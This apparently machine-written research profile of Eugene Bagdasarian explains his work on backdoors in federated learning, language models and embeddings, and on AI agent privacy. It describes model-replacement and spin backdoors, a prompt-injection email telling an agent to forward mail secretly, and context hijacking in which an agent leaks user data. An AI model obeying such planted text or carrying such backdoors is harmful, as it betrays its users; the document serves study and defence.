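# Eugene Bagdasarian: career and research from Cornell Tech to UMass Amherst

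## Degrees, posts, collaborators and awards

Eugene Bagdasarian is a computer scientist who studies how attackers can subvert AI systems or extract private data from them. He has been an assistant professor in the Manning College of Information and Computer Sciences at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass) since 2024, and he works part-time at Google as a senior research scientist. His earlier security research centred on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appear only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Much of his recent work concerns AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks for users by calling tools and exchanging messages.

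Agents raise a safety problem because they act on text that strangers write. In an example from Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, a user tells an agent to read new emails each morning and process what it can, and one of those emails instructs assistants to forward all incoming mail to an outside address and keep quiet about it. This is a prompt injection, which is text from an outside source that leads an agent to act against its user's wishes. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) call it the most critical vulnerability in deployed agents and note that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, puts it first among the risks of language-model applications. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google Cloud now checks agents' proposed actions with a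 design by Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai. Google Cloud's overview names neither of them, so the attribution relies on the university's note.

Bagdasarian's papers appear under two romanisations of his surname, so a search for them needs both spellings. He published as Bagdasaryan through his doctoral years and has mostly published as Bagdasarian since 2024. Of the three 2024 conference papers in his CV, one has the old spelling and two have the new. He gives no reason for the change in his CV or on his homepage.

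### Moscow, Cisco and Cornell Tech

Bagdasarian writes on his homepage that he grew up in Tashkent, Uzbekistan. He studied computer science at Bauman Moscow State Technical University from 2009 to 2016, earning a bachelor's degree in 2013 and an engineer's degree in 2016, both summa cum laude. In August 2013 he began a year-long internship at Cisco Systems in Boston, where he built parts of a web application for data analytics. He stayed with Cisco as a software engineer from 2014 to 2016 while finishing his engineer's degree. His UMass Amherst faculty profile confirms the Bauman degree and the Cisco post, but the years come only from his CV.

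He began his PhD in 2016 at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City, received a master's degree in 2019 and finished the PhD in 2023. His first Cornell publication was a 2016 technical report on fast group communication between servers, written with Ken Birman, Robbert van Renesse and others. In spring 2017 he helped teach a course on networked and distributed systems, and the department gave him a teaching award for it.

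His two advisers had rather different interests. Vitaly Shmatikov works on computer security and became known for showing how little protection "anonymous" data can offer. He and Arvind Narayanan re-identified people in a set of film ratings from which Netflix had removed the identifiers. Their paper on this won the 2008 Award for Outstanding Research in Privacy Enhancing Technologies (Shostack + Friends Blog, *Congratulations to the PET Award Winners*, 2008). Shmatikov and Reza Shokri later introduced membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data.

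Deborah Estrin came to privacy as someone who wanted to make use of personal data. The MacArthur Foundation's *About Deborah's Work* credits her with fundamental contributions to internet routing and with the foundational protocols for wireless sensor networks, which connect many small devices that record conditions in one environment. She later studied what she calls "small data", the traces a person leaves through phones, fitness trackers and online services. In 2011 she and collaborators launched Open mHealth, open-source software for turning such traces into health applications. She received a MacArthur Fellowship in 2018 and the IEEE John von Neumann Medal in 2022, both listed in *Deborah Estrin*, a profile from NITRD, the US government's programme for coordinating computing research.

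The doctoral publications divide roughly along the same line. Shmatikov co-wrote the papers on backdoors and a 2019 paper on the accuracy lost when models are trained with differential privacy. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation, usually by adding noise. Estrin co-wrote work on recommendation software and on Ancile, a system that controls what applications may do with a user's data. Both advisers co-wrote his 2020 paper on backdoors in federated learning, which trains one shared model from updates computed on many users' devices, so that their raw data stays there. He was therefore working on privacy engineering from early in the doctorate, which makes it doubtful that he started with security and took up privacy later.

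His CV lists three summer internships. At Amazon in Seattle in 2018, he worked on a recommendation engine for the Alexa voice assistant. At Google Research in New York in 2020, he studied ways to compute statistics over many phones without collecting each user's data. At Apple in Cupertino in 2021, he worked on federated learning and language models. *Eugene Bagdasarian*, a profile by the funder Schmidt Sciences, also names Amazon and Apple among his industry experience, but the dates and projects depend on his CV. There is separate published evidence of his time at Google. *Towards Sparse Federated Analytics* (Bagdasaryan, Gascón and colleagues, 2021) presented a way to map where people are from their phones' location data under differential privacy, and according to a footnote, the algorithm was developed while he was at Google.

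### The 2023 talks, Google and UMass

Between January and April 2023, near the end of his doctorate, Bagdasarian gave a talk titled "Untrustworthy Machine Learning: How to Balance Security, Accuracy, and Privacy?" at eight institutions. He gave it first at UCLA, then at UMass, the German security research centre CISPA, McGill, the University of Washington, Boston University, Columbia and Michigan.

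He gave the UMass talk on 22 February, and UMass Amherst's *Security Seminar* (2023) has the abstract, under the old spelling of his name. It begins by explaining that developers now build machine-learning systems with other people's code and pretrained models, train them on data from many contributors, and sometimes run the training on users' own devices. Each of these practices gives outsiders some control over the training data or the training process, which they could use to plant a backdoor. He promised to identify new threats of this kind and to propose defences that would not require disruptive changes to companies' training infrastructure. The abstract mentions privacy as one of three things to be balanced and as a reason companies train on users' devices, but it does not mention agents.

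He joined Google Research the same year. His CV lists the post as part-time for the whole period, "2023 – Present", without separating out the time before he had a university job. In December 2023 he co-organised a workshop on backdoors at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. By May 2024 he had released his first paper on agents, with Google Research as his only affiliation. He started at UMass that fall and kept his Google post, where he says he works on the privacy and security of agents.

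### Co-authors

At Cornell, most of Bagdasarian's co-authors were students or faculty connected to his two advisers. Andreas Veit and Yiqing Hua worked with him on backdoors in federated learning, Omid Poursaeed on differential privacy, and Longqi Yang on recommendation systems. The Ancile group was larger and included Eleanor Birrell, Nate Foster and Fred Schneider. Bagdasarian and Shmatikov were still publishing together in 2025, on images that carry hidden instructions for AI models.

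Adrià Gascón, Peter Kairouz, Kallista Bonawitz, Marco Gruteser and Stefan Mellem, all from Google, co-authored the location-heatmap paper with Bagdasarian. All but Bonawitz also worked with him on later papers about what agents and assistants may disclose. Kairouz and Gruteser co-authored *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, May 2024). According to its contributions note, Bagdasarian led the conception and framing, and Ren Yi led the experiments. Mellem co-authored CI-Bench, which tests whether AI assistants respect contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means information flowing according to the norms of the context it belongs to. Bagdasarian leaves CI-Bench out of his CV, but its full author list appears in the references of *AgentPrivArena* (2026). Gascón and Gruteser co-authored a 2025 paper on how models reason about privacy when the context is ambiguous.

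Colleagues from a 2020 internship on private statistics made up much of the team that worked on agent privacy four years later. Shared authorship doesn't prove that the ideas carried over too, but it makes a complete break between the two subjects less plausible. The new collaborators included Yi, Sewoong Oh and Daniel Ramage at Google, and Sahra Ghalebikesabi and Borja Balle at Google DeepMind in London.

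At UMass his closest faculty collaborators are Amir Houmansadr and Shlomo Zilberstein. Outside the university, he has written several papers with Sahar Abdelnabi, a researcher at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen who was at Microsoft when the two first published together in 2025. He also still publishes with some earlier collaborators, including Kairouz, who co-wrote a 2025 paper with Bagdasarian, Houmansadr and their student Dzung Pham on whether language models can recognise people's names.

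### Honours and grants

Bagdasarian's first research fellowship came in 2019 from the Digital Life Initiative at Cornell Tech, which supports doctoral students for an academic year. Its fellows need not be strictly engineers. Diana Freed, another Cornell student in the 2019–20 group, combined computer security with psychology and law to study technology as a tool of abuse, according to Facebook Research. Bagdasarian spoke at the initiative in February 2020 on how to evaluate privacy-preserving techniques in machine learning.

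In 2021 he became one of fifteen Apple Scholars in AI and machine learning. The fellowship gives a doctoral student two years of funding and mentorship from the company, and the chance of an internship. Apple (2021) listed his field as "Privacy Preserving Machine Learning", and he was the only scholar in that category. He had published two of his backdoor papers by then, so Apple classed him as a privacy researcher at a time when much of his work consisted of attacks.

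Cornell Tech gave Bagdasarian its PhD Excellence Award in 2023. His CV is the only source for the award and gives no further detail.

In 2024, a paper by Tingwei Zhang, Rishi Jha, Bagdasarian and Shmatikov won a Distinguished Paper Award at USENIX Security, one of the leading academic conferences on computer security. The paper is about slightly altered images and sounds that an AI system matches with something unrelated. In UMass Amherst's announcement, *Bagdasarian Wins Distinguished Paper Award at 2024 USENIX Security Symposium*, Bagdasarian traces part of the inspiration to his childhood, when he attended an art school in Tashkent and admired Dalí and Bosch. The university presented the award as news about its new professor, but three of the four authors were at Cornell, and the collaboration came out of his years there.

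His largest listed grant is a 2025 award from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, for a project on how AI agents can judge whether to trust one another. He is the principal investigator and Zilberstein is the co-investigator. The amount, $500,000, appears only in his CV; Schmidt Sciences confirms the award and the partnership but gives no figure. The funder first listed the grant under "AI Safety Science" and now lists it under "Science of Trustworthy AI". Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues for funding academics because the leading AI companies carry out most safety research on the largest models, but their commercial incentives favour product improvements over basic safety science.

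### Labs, students and courses at UMass

Bagdasarian co-leads two groups at the university, the AI Security Lab with Houmansadr and the AI Safety Initiative with Zilberstein. The initiative's scope is broader than Bagdasarian's own research, and its listed focus areas are alignment, robustness, interpretability and governance. Zilberstein has been at UMass since 1993. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Shlomo Zilberstein*, he studies how autonomous agents should plan when they lack the time or computing power to find the best decision.

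Three doctoral students work with Bagdasarian. He is the sole advisor of Abhinav Kumar, who started in 2024, and co-advises Pham and Jeong with Houmansadr. Pham and Jeong were both at UMass before Bagdasarian arrived. Pham (2026) dates the start of his doctorate to 2022, and Jeong, who publishes as Hyejun and also goes by June, began in August 2023. According to Bagdasarian's CV, he began co-advising both in 2025. Pham spent the summer of 2025 as an intern at the browser company Brave and published the resulting work with Kleomenis Katevas and Hamed Haddadi, who had co-authored a 2020 preprint about federated learning with Bagdasarian.

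Bagdasarian teaches an undergraduate introduction to security (spring 2025 and 2026) and a graduate course on trustworthy and responsible AI (fall 2025 and 2026). Between fall 2024 and fall 2025 he also ran three rounds of a research seminar on the security and privacy of generative AI, which Pham helped to organise in 2025. According to the spring 2025 programme from UMass Amherst AI Security (2025), students were asked to attend weekly talks and write two thorough critiques. Speakers came from universities and from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Abdelnabi spoke on 10 February about securing networks of agents, and Edoardo Debenedetti of ETH Zurich was scheduled to speak in April on defeating prompt injections by design. Bagdasarian also co-organises Pioneer Leaders in AI and Robotics, which introduces high-school students in western Massachusetts to robotics and AI safety.

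## Doctoral research on backdoors and the costs of privacy protection

### Model replacement in federated learning

In each round of federated learning, a server sends the current model to a random selection of participants, such as phones whose keyboards suggest the next word. Each participant trains the model on local data and returns the changes, which the server averages into the next version. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues showed that a single participant could exploit this averaging to plant a backdoor. The paper appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2020.

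The server follows this rule:

G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) Σ(L_i − G(t))

Here G(t) is the shared model in round t, L_i is participant i's version after local training, n is the total number of participants, and η is a learning rate that sets how far one round can move the shared model. The sum runs over the participants selected for that round.

Suppose that n is 100, η is 10 and the server selects 10 participants, which makes the rule a plain average. One of the model's weights is 2, and an attacker wants to change it to 3. Late in training the honest participants' changes largely cancel out, so we can treat their sum as zero. If the attacker submits 3, the server multiplies the change of 1 by 10/100 and the weight moves only to 2.1. Later rounds of honest training soon erase that change. But if the attacker multiplies the change by n/η, which is 10, and submits 12, the server computes 2 + 0.1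 × 10 = 3. Doing this to every weight at once replaces the shared model with the attacker's, which is why the method is called model replacement. An attacker who doesn't know n or η can raise the multiplier each round and check whether the backdoor works.

The first experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, with 100 participants and 10 selected per round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. An unaltered photograph of such a car is enough to trigger the backdoor. After one attacker took part in one round, accuracy on the backdoor task jumped to roughly 100% and then declined gradually, while accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed the same. Poisoned training data without the scaling step failed to plant the backdoor in one round. The test was narrow, though, because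 it used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three photographs for each feature, and no honest participant had any pictures with that feature.

The second experiment trained a next-word predictor on posts by about 80,000 Reddit users, each of whom counted as a participant. One of the backdoors made the model suggest "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". With scaling, eight compromised participants were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. An attacker who only poisoned data would need far more, but the paper gives two different figures. Its introduction gives 400 participants, while its results section gives 2.5% of participants, which is about 2,000.

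Secure aggregation can hide a scaled update. Individual updates can leak the data behind them, so federated systems may use this cryptographic protocol, which lets the server see only the combined result. In the example above, the server could not see that one participant submitted 12 while everyone else submitted something near 2, or who sent the 12. Where a server can inspect updates, an attacker can also train the malicious one to look normal to an anomaly detector.

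Researchers, several of them at Google, soon questioned how much of this would carry over to real deployments. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested model replacement on handwritten digits from 3,383 people and let honest participants hold correctly labelled examples of the digits under attack. Their main defence was clipping, in which the server shrinks any update larger than a set limit. Most honest updates had a size below 2, and a limit of 3 stopped the backdoor while barely reducing the model's normal accuracy. The attack also weakened when attackers made up less than 1% of participants. Clipping was less effective in the Reddit text experiments of *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), where three backdoors kept 60% to 70% accuracy after clipping with a different limit.

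Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, objected to the number of devices that such attacks assume. They argued that an attacker has to break into each phone, avoid detection and keep the malicious code working as the app changes, and that anyone with those skills could make money from bank fraud or ransomware instead. They put the practical limit for attackers who manipulate updates directly at about 0.01% of devices. The Reddit result, which used eight of 80,000 participants, is at that limit, but in an app with a billion installations the same share is 100,000 phones. The team's experiments tested attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy rather than backdoors, so they are better evidence for the difficulty of compromising enough devices than for any claim that backdoors would fail. The researchers also reported that plain averaging, the rule that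 model replacement exploits, was the only one that deployed applications used at the time. Three of the four authors, Amir Houmansadr, Peter Kairouz and Daniel Ramage, later wrote papers with Bagdasarian.

Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) still make a weaker form of the objection in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*. They call model replacement "less realistic" because it typically requires privileged access and precise control over the aggregation process. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues assumed only that the attacker controls one or a few participants' devices, and they explicitly ruled out control of aggregation. Update clipping and the cost of hijacking phones are better reasons to doubt that the attack is realistic.

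Defences have improved since 2018, but many still fail when the attacker knows about them. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) broke 13 defences with at most four malicious participants out of 20. They argue that which defences fail depends on how far the malicious update is from the honest ones. Outlier detection and limits on update size catch large deviations, such as those of model replacement, but miss small ones. Retraining the model on a little clean data removes weakly planted backdoors but not strong ones. Their best combinations of the two approaches worked in every setting they tried, even against an attacker who could see all the honest updates. One participant in 20 is 5%, so these experiments resemble a consortium of hospitals or banks more than the users of a phone keyboard. Scaled updates are still part of the standard threat, and *FedSurrogate* (2026),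 a recent defence, is designed for attackers who can send them.

### Who loses accuracy under differential privacy

The usual method of training a model with differential privacy also uses clipping, combined with random noise. The 2018 paper tested this combination as a defence, with 1,000 participants in a round. Backdoors still worked when the attacker controlled 5% of the participants, and settings strict enough to stop the attack also damaged the model's normal predictions. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) examined how that kind of damage differs between groups of people.

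Formally, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record, and any set A of possible results,

Pr[M(d) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ A] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ make the guarantee stricter. The standard method for providing it computes a gradient for each training example, which is the size and direction of the adjustment based on that example. It shortens every gradient that exceeds a fixed limit, sums the results and adds noise to the total.

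Examples from rare groups tend to have large gradients. A model soon learns what most of its data has in common, so common examples then produce only small adjustments. It still gets the rare ones wrong, so they produce large adjustments, which clipping reduces the most. Each batch also contains few rare examples to outweigh the noise.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov isolated the effect with handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit, so a batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on the 8s and 99% on the 2s, the digit they chose for comparison. Clipping or noise alone lowered accuracy on the 8s to 93%. Together they lowered it to 77%, while accuracy on the 2s was still 98%. After 60 passes through the data, the average gradient for the 8s still had a length of about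 110, compared with 11 for the common digits, and clipping limited gradients to a length of 1. Longer training did not close the accuracy gap. Larger batches narrowed it but weakened the privacy guarantee.

They found the same pattern in data about people. In one test, they trained a gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. In another, a model classified the sentiment of 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Private training reduced accuracy more for the smaller group in both tests, though the paper shows the losses only in charts. The tweet test was partly artificial because the researchers added an emoji to about 90% of the tweets, chosen to match each tweet's sentiment and dialect, so that the private model would learn the task reasonably quickly.

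Group size only partly explains the loss of accuracy. In a test on photographs of plants and animals, the private model recognised reptiles well even though they were relatively rare. In a federated word predictor, accuracy fell for people who used between 500 and 1,000 different words but stayed about the same for those with larger vocabularies. This fits poorly with the paper's abstract, which says that users with bigger vocabularies lose the most. The digit experiment is the firmest evidence because only one thing changes at a time.

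Later researchers worked on measuring and reducing the effect. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) appeared within a year. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) used a measure that compares how much accuracy each group loses through private training. Its experiments applied the measure to a training method called DPSGD-Global-Adapt and compared classes 2 and 8, the same labels as in the 2019 study.

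Bagdasarian also helped build systems that protect data. One was Ancile (2019), which sets rules for applications using an approach called use-based privacy. Access controls typically determine who may obtain data, while use-based rules also govern what happens to it afterwards. A 2020 preprint with several of the same co-authors, *Policy-based federated learning*, applied similar rules to model training. The press coverage listed in Bagdasarian's CV includes a June 2020 *Cornell Chronicle* article about a platform, apparently Ancile, that lets users control their personal data.

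The location-heatmap paper from his time at Google, published in a privacy journal in 2022, combined differential privacy with secure aggregation so that the server never saw any one phone's report. Four years earlier, he had shown that secure aggregation also hides attackers. A heatmap is less risky than a shared model in one respect, because a false report can distort a count but cannot hide a trigger for later use.

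### Poisoned code and spun language models

Federated learning lets outsiders influence training, but a company that trains on its own machines with its own data still uses other people's code. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), which appeared at USENIX Security in 2021, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov put the attack in the code that computes the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The altered code creates poisoned examples during training and adds a backdoor objective to the normal one. The attack is "blind" because the attacker never sees the data, the running code or the finished model. In one demonstration, a model that should only count the faces in a photograph also learned to recognise particular people. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) explains that routine software tests would miss the change because training still looks normal. A review of the field, *Backdoor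 Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), notes that loss code is hard to audit. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov accept that inspecting the source code can expose the attack. ZDNet covered the attack in August 2021.

The two returned to backdoors, this time to defend against them, in Mithridates, a 2024 paper whose subtitle gives its aim as "auditing and boosting backdoor resistance" in machine-learning pipelines. They had released a first version in February 2023, before Bagdasarian's first paper on agents. He kept working on backdoors afterward, publishing *Backdooring bias into text-to-image models* with Houmansadr and two others at USENIX Security in 2025.

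Earlier backdoors made a model give a wrong answer. *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021), published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022, describes one that keeps the answer plausible but changes its slant. A summariser with this backdoor works normally until an article mentions a name chosen by the attacker, and then it writes a favourable, hostile or insulting summary, depending on what the attacker wants. The attack relies on an article having many acceptable summaries, so it would not work for a task with one right answer.

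An attacker won't have thousands of flattering summaries about a new politician or product to train on, so the method uses ordinary news articles and replaces a name in both the article and its summary with the trigger word. A second model, a sentiment classifier, supplies the slant by scoring the summariser's output during training. The classifier takes words as input, but the summariser produces probabilities over words, and picking the most likely word at each position would break the chain of calculation that training depends on. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead gave the classifier a blend of word vectors, weighted by probability, which they call pseudo-words. The training objective rewards accurate summaries of ordinary text and the chosen slant on text with the trigger. It also rewards accuracy on text with the trigger and penalises slant on other text, but gives these two goals less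 weight.

They tested this mainly on BART, a summariser with 140 million parameters, using BBC news articles and the trigger word "Bolshevik". When articles contained the trigger, the original model's summaries were positive 41.2% of the time and the spun model's 65.3% of the time. Without the trigger, the spun model's summaries were positive 40.3% of the time. Summary quality fell only slightly, with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, dropping from 41.7 to 40.2. The slant could be crude, as in a summary of an article about an escaped lion that described "a badass lion".

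The gains may partly reflect quirks of the classifier that graded the summaries, since it was also used to train the model. On a larger collection of news articles, the share of positive summaries rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%. The researchers did not test the summaries on human readers and left the question of whether such text persuades anyone to later studies. The models were also tiny by current standards.

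Spin can spread from one model to another, but it weakens. When a victim trained a clean model on data that included a spun model's summaries, 53.7% of the new model's summaries of articles with the trigger were positive. When the victim instead trained a spun summariser further on clean data, the figure was 44.8%, not far above the original 41.2%.

The proposed countermeasure does not require access to a model's internals. A tester inserts candidate names into a set of texts, runs the model with and without each name, and measures how much the meaning of the output changes. A name that changes it far more than the others is probably a trigger. In a trial with 40 company names, the method correctly identified "Twitter" as the trigger in all three spun models. "Facebook" also scored high, probably because the two words are close in meaning. An attacker can train the model to change its output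 less, but this also weakens the spin. The method's main weakness is that the tester has to guess the trigger in advance and run the model on the whole test set for each guess.

This paper drew more press coverage than any other from his doctorate. In December 2021, VentureBeat wrote about "propaganda-as-a-service", a phrase from the paper. In October 2022, the security writer Bruce Schneier covered it on his blog under the title "Adversarial ML Attack that Secretly Gives a Language Model a Point of View", and the author Cory Doctorow wrote about it the same month. On his CV, Bagdasarian also lists an April 2023 article in *The Economist*, "It doesn't take much to make machine-learning algorithms go awry", without linking it to a particular paper. The headline suggests a broader piece about tampering with training.

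### Adversarial illusions

In a later project, Bagdasarian, Shmatikov and two Cornell students attacked models that had already been trained, rather than interfering with training. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) studied encoders that turn pictures, sounds and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. A good encoder gives related things similar embeddings, so the embedding of a dog photograph is close to that of a recording of barking. Other programs can then label, search or describe the photograph using only its embedding.

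An adversarial illusion is a picture or sound with changes so slight that a person sees or hears nothing odd, but whose embedding sits next to something the attacker has chosen. If x is the original, δ the change, y the target and θ the encoder, the attacker looks for a small δ that minimises

1 − cos(θ(x + δ), θ(y))

The cosine is close to 1 when two embeddings point the same way. Genuine matches across different media are only loosely aligned, even for an image of a dog and the sound of its bark. An attacker who optimises directly can therefore place a false match closer to the target than any true one. The attacker doesn't need to know what the embedding is for, since the false match affects every program that relies on the encoder.

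Illusions fooled ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two openly available encoders, more than 99% of the time on classification tasks when the attack had full access to the encoders' internals. Illusions built on a different open encoder, OpenCLIP, worked 100% of the time on ImageBind and 90% on AudioCLIP for image classification. The hardest target was Titan, a commercial Amazon encoder that outsiders can only query. The researchers built illusions on open encoders, refined them by querying Titan, and succeeded on 42% of their image-classification examples, so keeping Titan's internals secret did not prevent the attack.

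When the paper won its award in 2024, UMass Amherst quoted Bagdasarian crediting Shmatikov with the link to René Magritte, whose paintings contrast words with images. One illusion makes the encoder match Magritte's painting of an apple with his line "Everything we see hides another thing". Bagdasarian also said that practical defences needed further study.

Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) have since proposed such a defence in *Breaking the Illusion*. It uses a generative model to produce several cleaned-up versions of a suspect input, then takes the answer on which the versions agree. This cut the attack's success on ImageBind to near zero. Such defences need testing against attackers who know how they work, because simpler ones have failed that test. Zhang and colleagues got past a defence based on JPEG compression in 88% and 94% of attempts when they designed their illusions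 to survive it.

They say the systems at risk include personal assistants that process emails and messages, and tools that summarise web pages. This software handles material that its user neither wrote nor checked, and they argue that it should treat all such material as potentially hostile.

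## Work at Google on what AI agents may share and do

Bagdasarian's first papers on agents, written at Google, dealt with the risk that strangers could use messages to get an agent to reveal its user's private data. He and his colleagues used contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's norm-based theory of privacy, to decide what an agent should withhold.

### Contextual integrity in a restaurant booking

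Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for dinner, and the restaurant asks for a phone number. Contextual integrity describes this flow of information with five parameters:

- The sender is the agent, acting for the user.
- The receiver is the restaurant.
- The subject, meaning the person the information is about, is the user.
- The information type is a phone number.
- The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes. Here the agent shares the number because the restaurant has asked for it.

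Restaurants normally ask for a phone number, so this flow fits the norm. But *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) points out that changing any one of the five parameters can change what people expect. A list of the user's medications would be out of place in a restaurant booking, although a doctor's office may need it, and so would the phone number if the agent sent it to an advertiser. An agent therefore can't rely on a fixed list of sensitive data to decide what to share.

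Nissenbaum also founded the Digital Life Initiative, which gave Bagdasarian his first fellowship, but that alone isn't evidence that she influenced his research.

### AirGapAgent

In the AirGapAgent paper of May 2024, Bagdasarian and colleagues introduced context hijacking, an attack in which an outside party misrepresents the situation so that an agent shares data it should withhold. In their main example, the other party to a restaurant booking claims that aliens have invaded and will attack Earth unless the agent reveals everything, starting with the user's age. The agent agreed in one response, reasoning that an age was a small concession given the threat, but in another it suspected a scam and refused.

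Training a model to resist this attack is harder than training it to refuse requests that are always wrong, such as those for bomb-making instructions. Nearly every piece of personal data is appropriate to share in some situation, so the attacker only has to describe that situation convincingly. The researchers automated this step by asking a language model to invent one persuasive reason for sharing each item.

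Their defence keeps the attacker's story away from the model that decides which data to release:

1. The user states the task before the agent contacts anyone.
2. A first model, the minimiser, reads the task and the user's data and selects the items that the task needs.
3. A second model talks to the outside party and sees only the selected items.
4. If the outside party asks for anything else, the agent can refer the request to the user, who may approve it.

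If t is the task, U is all the user's data and q is the outside party's question, the design is

U_min = M(t, U)

answer = A(q, t, U_min)

where M is the minimiser and A is the model that holds the conversation. The question q appears only in the second line, so nothing the restaurant writes can affect which data the minimiser selects. A successful hijacking can still extract anything in U_min, but for a table booking that may be no more than a name, a phone number and an allergy.

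The researchers tested this on eight tasks and 20 invented user profiles, each with 26 items of information. They measured protection as the share of private items that the agent kept from the other side. The table gives the results for an easier subset of six tasks and 20 kinds of information.

| Model | Ordinary agent, plain questions | Ordinary agent, context hijacking | AirGapAgent, context hijacking |
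|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | 45.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7% | 37.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 31.4% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 34.8% | 90.9% |

On the full set, context hijacking cut the ordinary Gemini Ultra agent's protection from 88.5% to 33.1%, while AirGapAgent kept 93.2%. The tests counted an item as safe whenever the minimiser had removed it, so the remaining leaks came from the minimiser, and GPT-4 scored lower because it selected data less well.

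The defence also made the agent less useful. Under attack, AirGapAgent correctly supplied 87.3% of the items that were appropriate to share, compared with 98.2% for the ordinary Gemini Ultra agent.

The design depends heavily on a precise description of the task. When the researchers gave the minimiser only a broad domain, such as "recommend", instead of a specific request for film suggestions, average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without hijacking. Users who can't say in advance what a task will involve get less protection or have to answer more requests for approval. Those requests bring back part of the original problem, because a dishonest outside party can try to persuade the user instead of the agent.

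The tests were also simple, with one question and one answer per exchange, which the researchers described as the hardest setting for an attacker. A longer conversation would give the attacker more chances, although AirGapAgent would still limit the data available to take. Gemini Ultra wrote both the profiles and the labels for which items were appropriate to share. The researchers checked the labels by hand, but some were odd. One allowed an agent to tell a recruiter about the user's holiday preferences, on the grounds that an employer needs to schedule shifts.

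### Human judgements about forms

Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2024) used human judgements instead in *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*. Bagdasarian had a supporting role in this study, which appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Privacy Awareness for Information-Sharing Assistants*. Eight people judged whether each of 51 kinds of personal information was necessary for 14 kinds of online form, such as an application for a bank account. The researchers counted an item as necessary only if none of the eight disagreed, but they followed the law where it settled the matter.

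In the 2024 version, a Gemini Ultra assistant that had to censor itself filled in 21% of the fields it should have left blank and correctly completed 79% of those it should have filled in. The researchers then added a supervisor, a separate model call that approved or rejected each field before the assistant filled it in. When the supervisor had to describe the information flow in terms of contextual integrity before deciding, leakage fell to 1% and correct completion rose to 86%.

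Most of that privacy gain came from having any supervisor, since one that only answered yes or no cut leakage to 3%. With the smaller Gemini Pro, this simple supervisor leaked less than the one that reasoned about contextual integrity (1% against 4%), though it also completed fewer fields. These results are clearer evidence for separating roles, as AirGapAgent also does, than for using contextual integrity theory to prompt models.

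### Objections to this use of the theory

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model research applies contextual integrity inadequately. They list four basic claims of the theory. The first three are that privacy is the appropriate flow of information, that appropriate flows follow the norms of a social context, and that a description of a flow needs all five parameters. The fourth is that when a new kind of flow breaks an established norm, someone has to examine whether it is legitimate. This involves asking who gains and who loses, how the flow affects values such as fairness, and whether it serves the purpose of the context, which in medicine is to make people healthier.

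They checked nine works against these claims. In their assessment, AirGapAgent and the form-filling study met only the requirement to use five parameters. CI-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of synthetic chats and emails that Bagdasarian co-wrote, also treated privacy as the appropriate flow of information, but a few of its authors decided which flows were appropriate, and they acknowledged that their judgements might not reflect social norms. None of the nine works based its judgements on norms in the theory's sense or examined whether those norms were legitimate.

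Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that AirGapAgent reduces privacy to data minimisation, the principle of sharing no more than a task requires. Contextual integrity doesn't treat less sharing as better in itself. For example, American doctors must report certain diseases to the authorities, and the theory can endorse this even if patients dislike it, because it serves public health. They also object to treating survey answers as norms, as the form-filling study did. People's preferences are a starting point for finding a norm, but a majority can prefer something unjust.

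The description of AirGapAgent is fair. AirGapAgent replaces norms with short instructions such as "share information that can help with the task", and explicitly leaves the analysis of norms to later work. But the objection affects the paper's privacy claims more than whether the defence works, since keeping the attacker away from the minimiser would help under any rule for selecting data. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu themselves say that the discrepancies don't make the existing work obsolete, and recommend that such papers claim only to take inspiration from contextual integrity.

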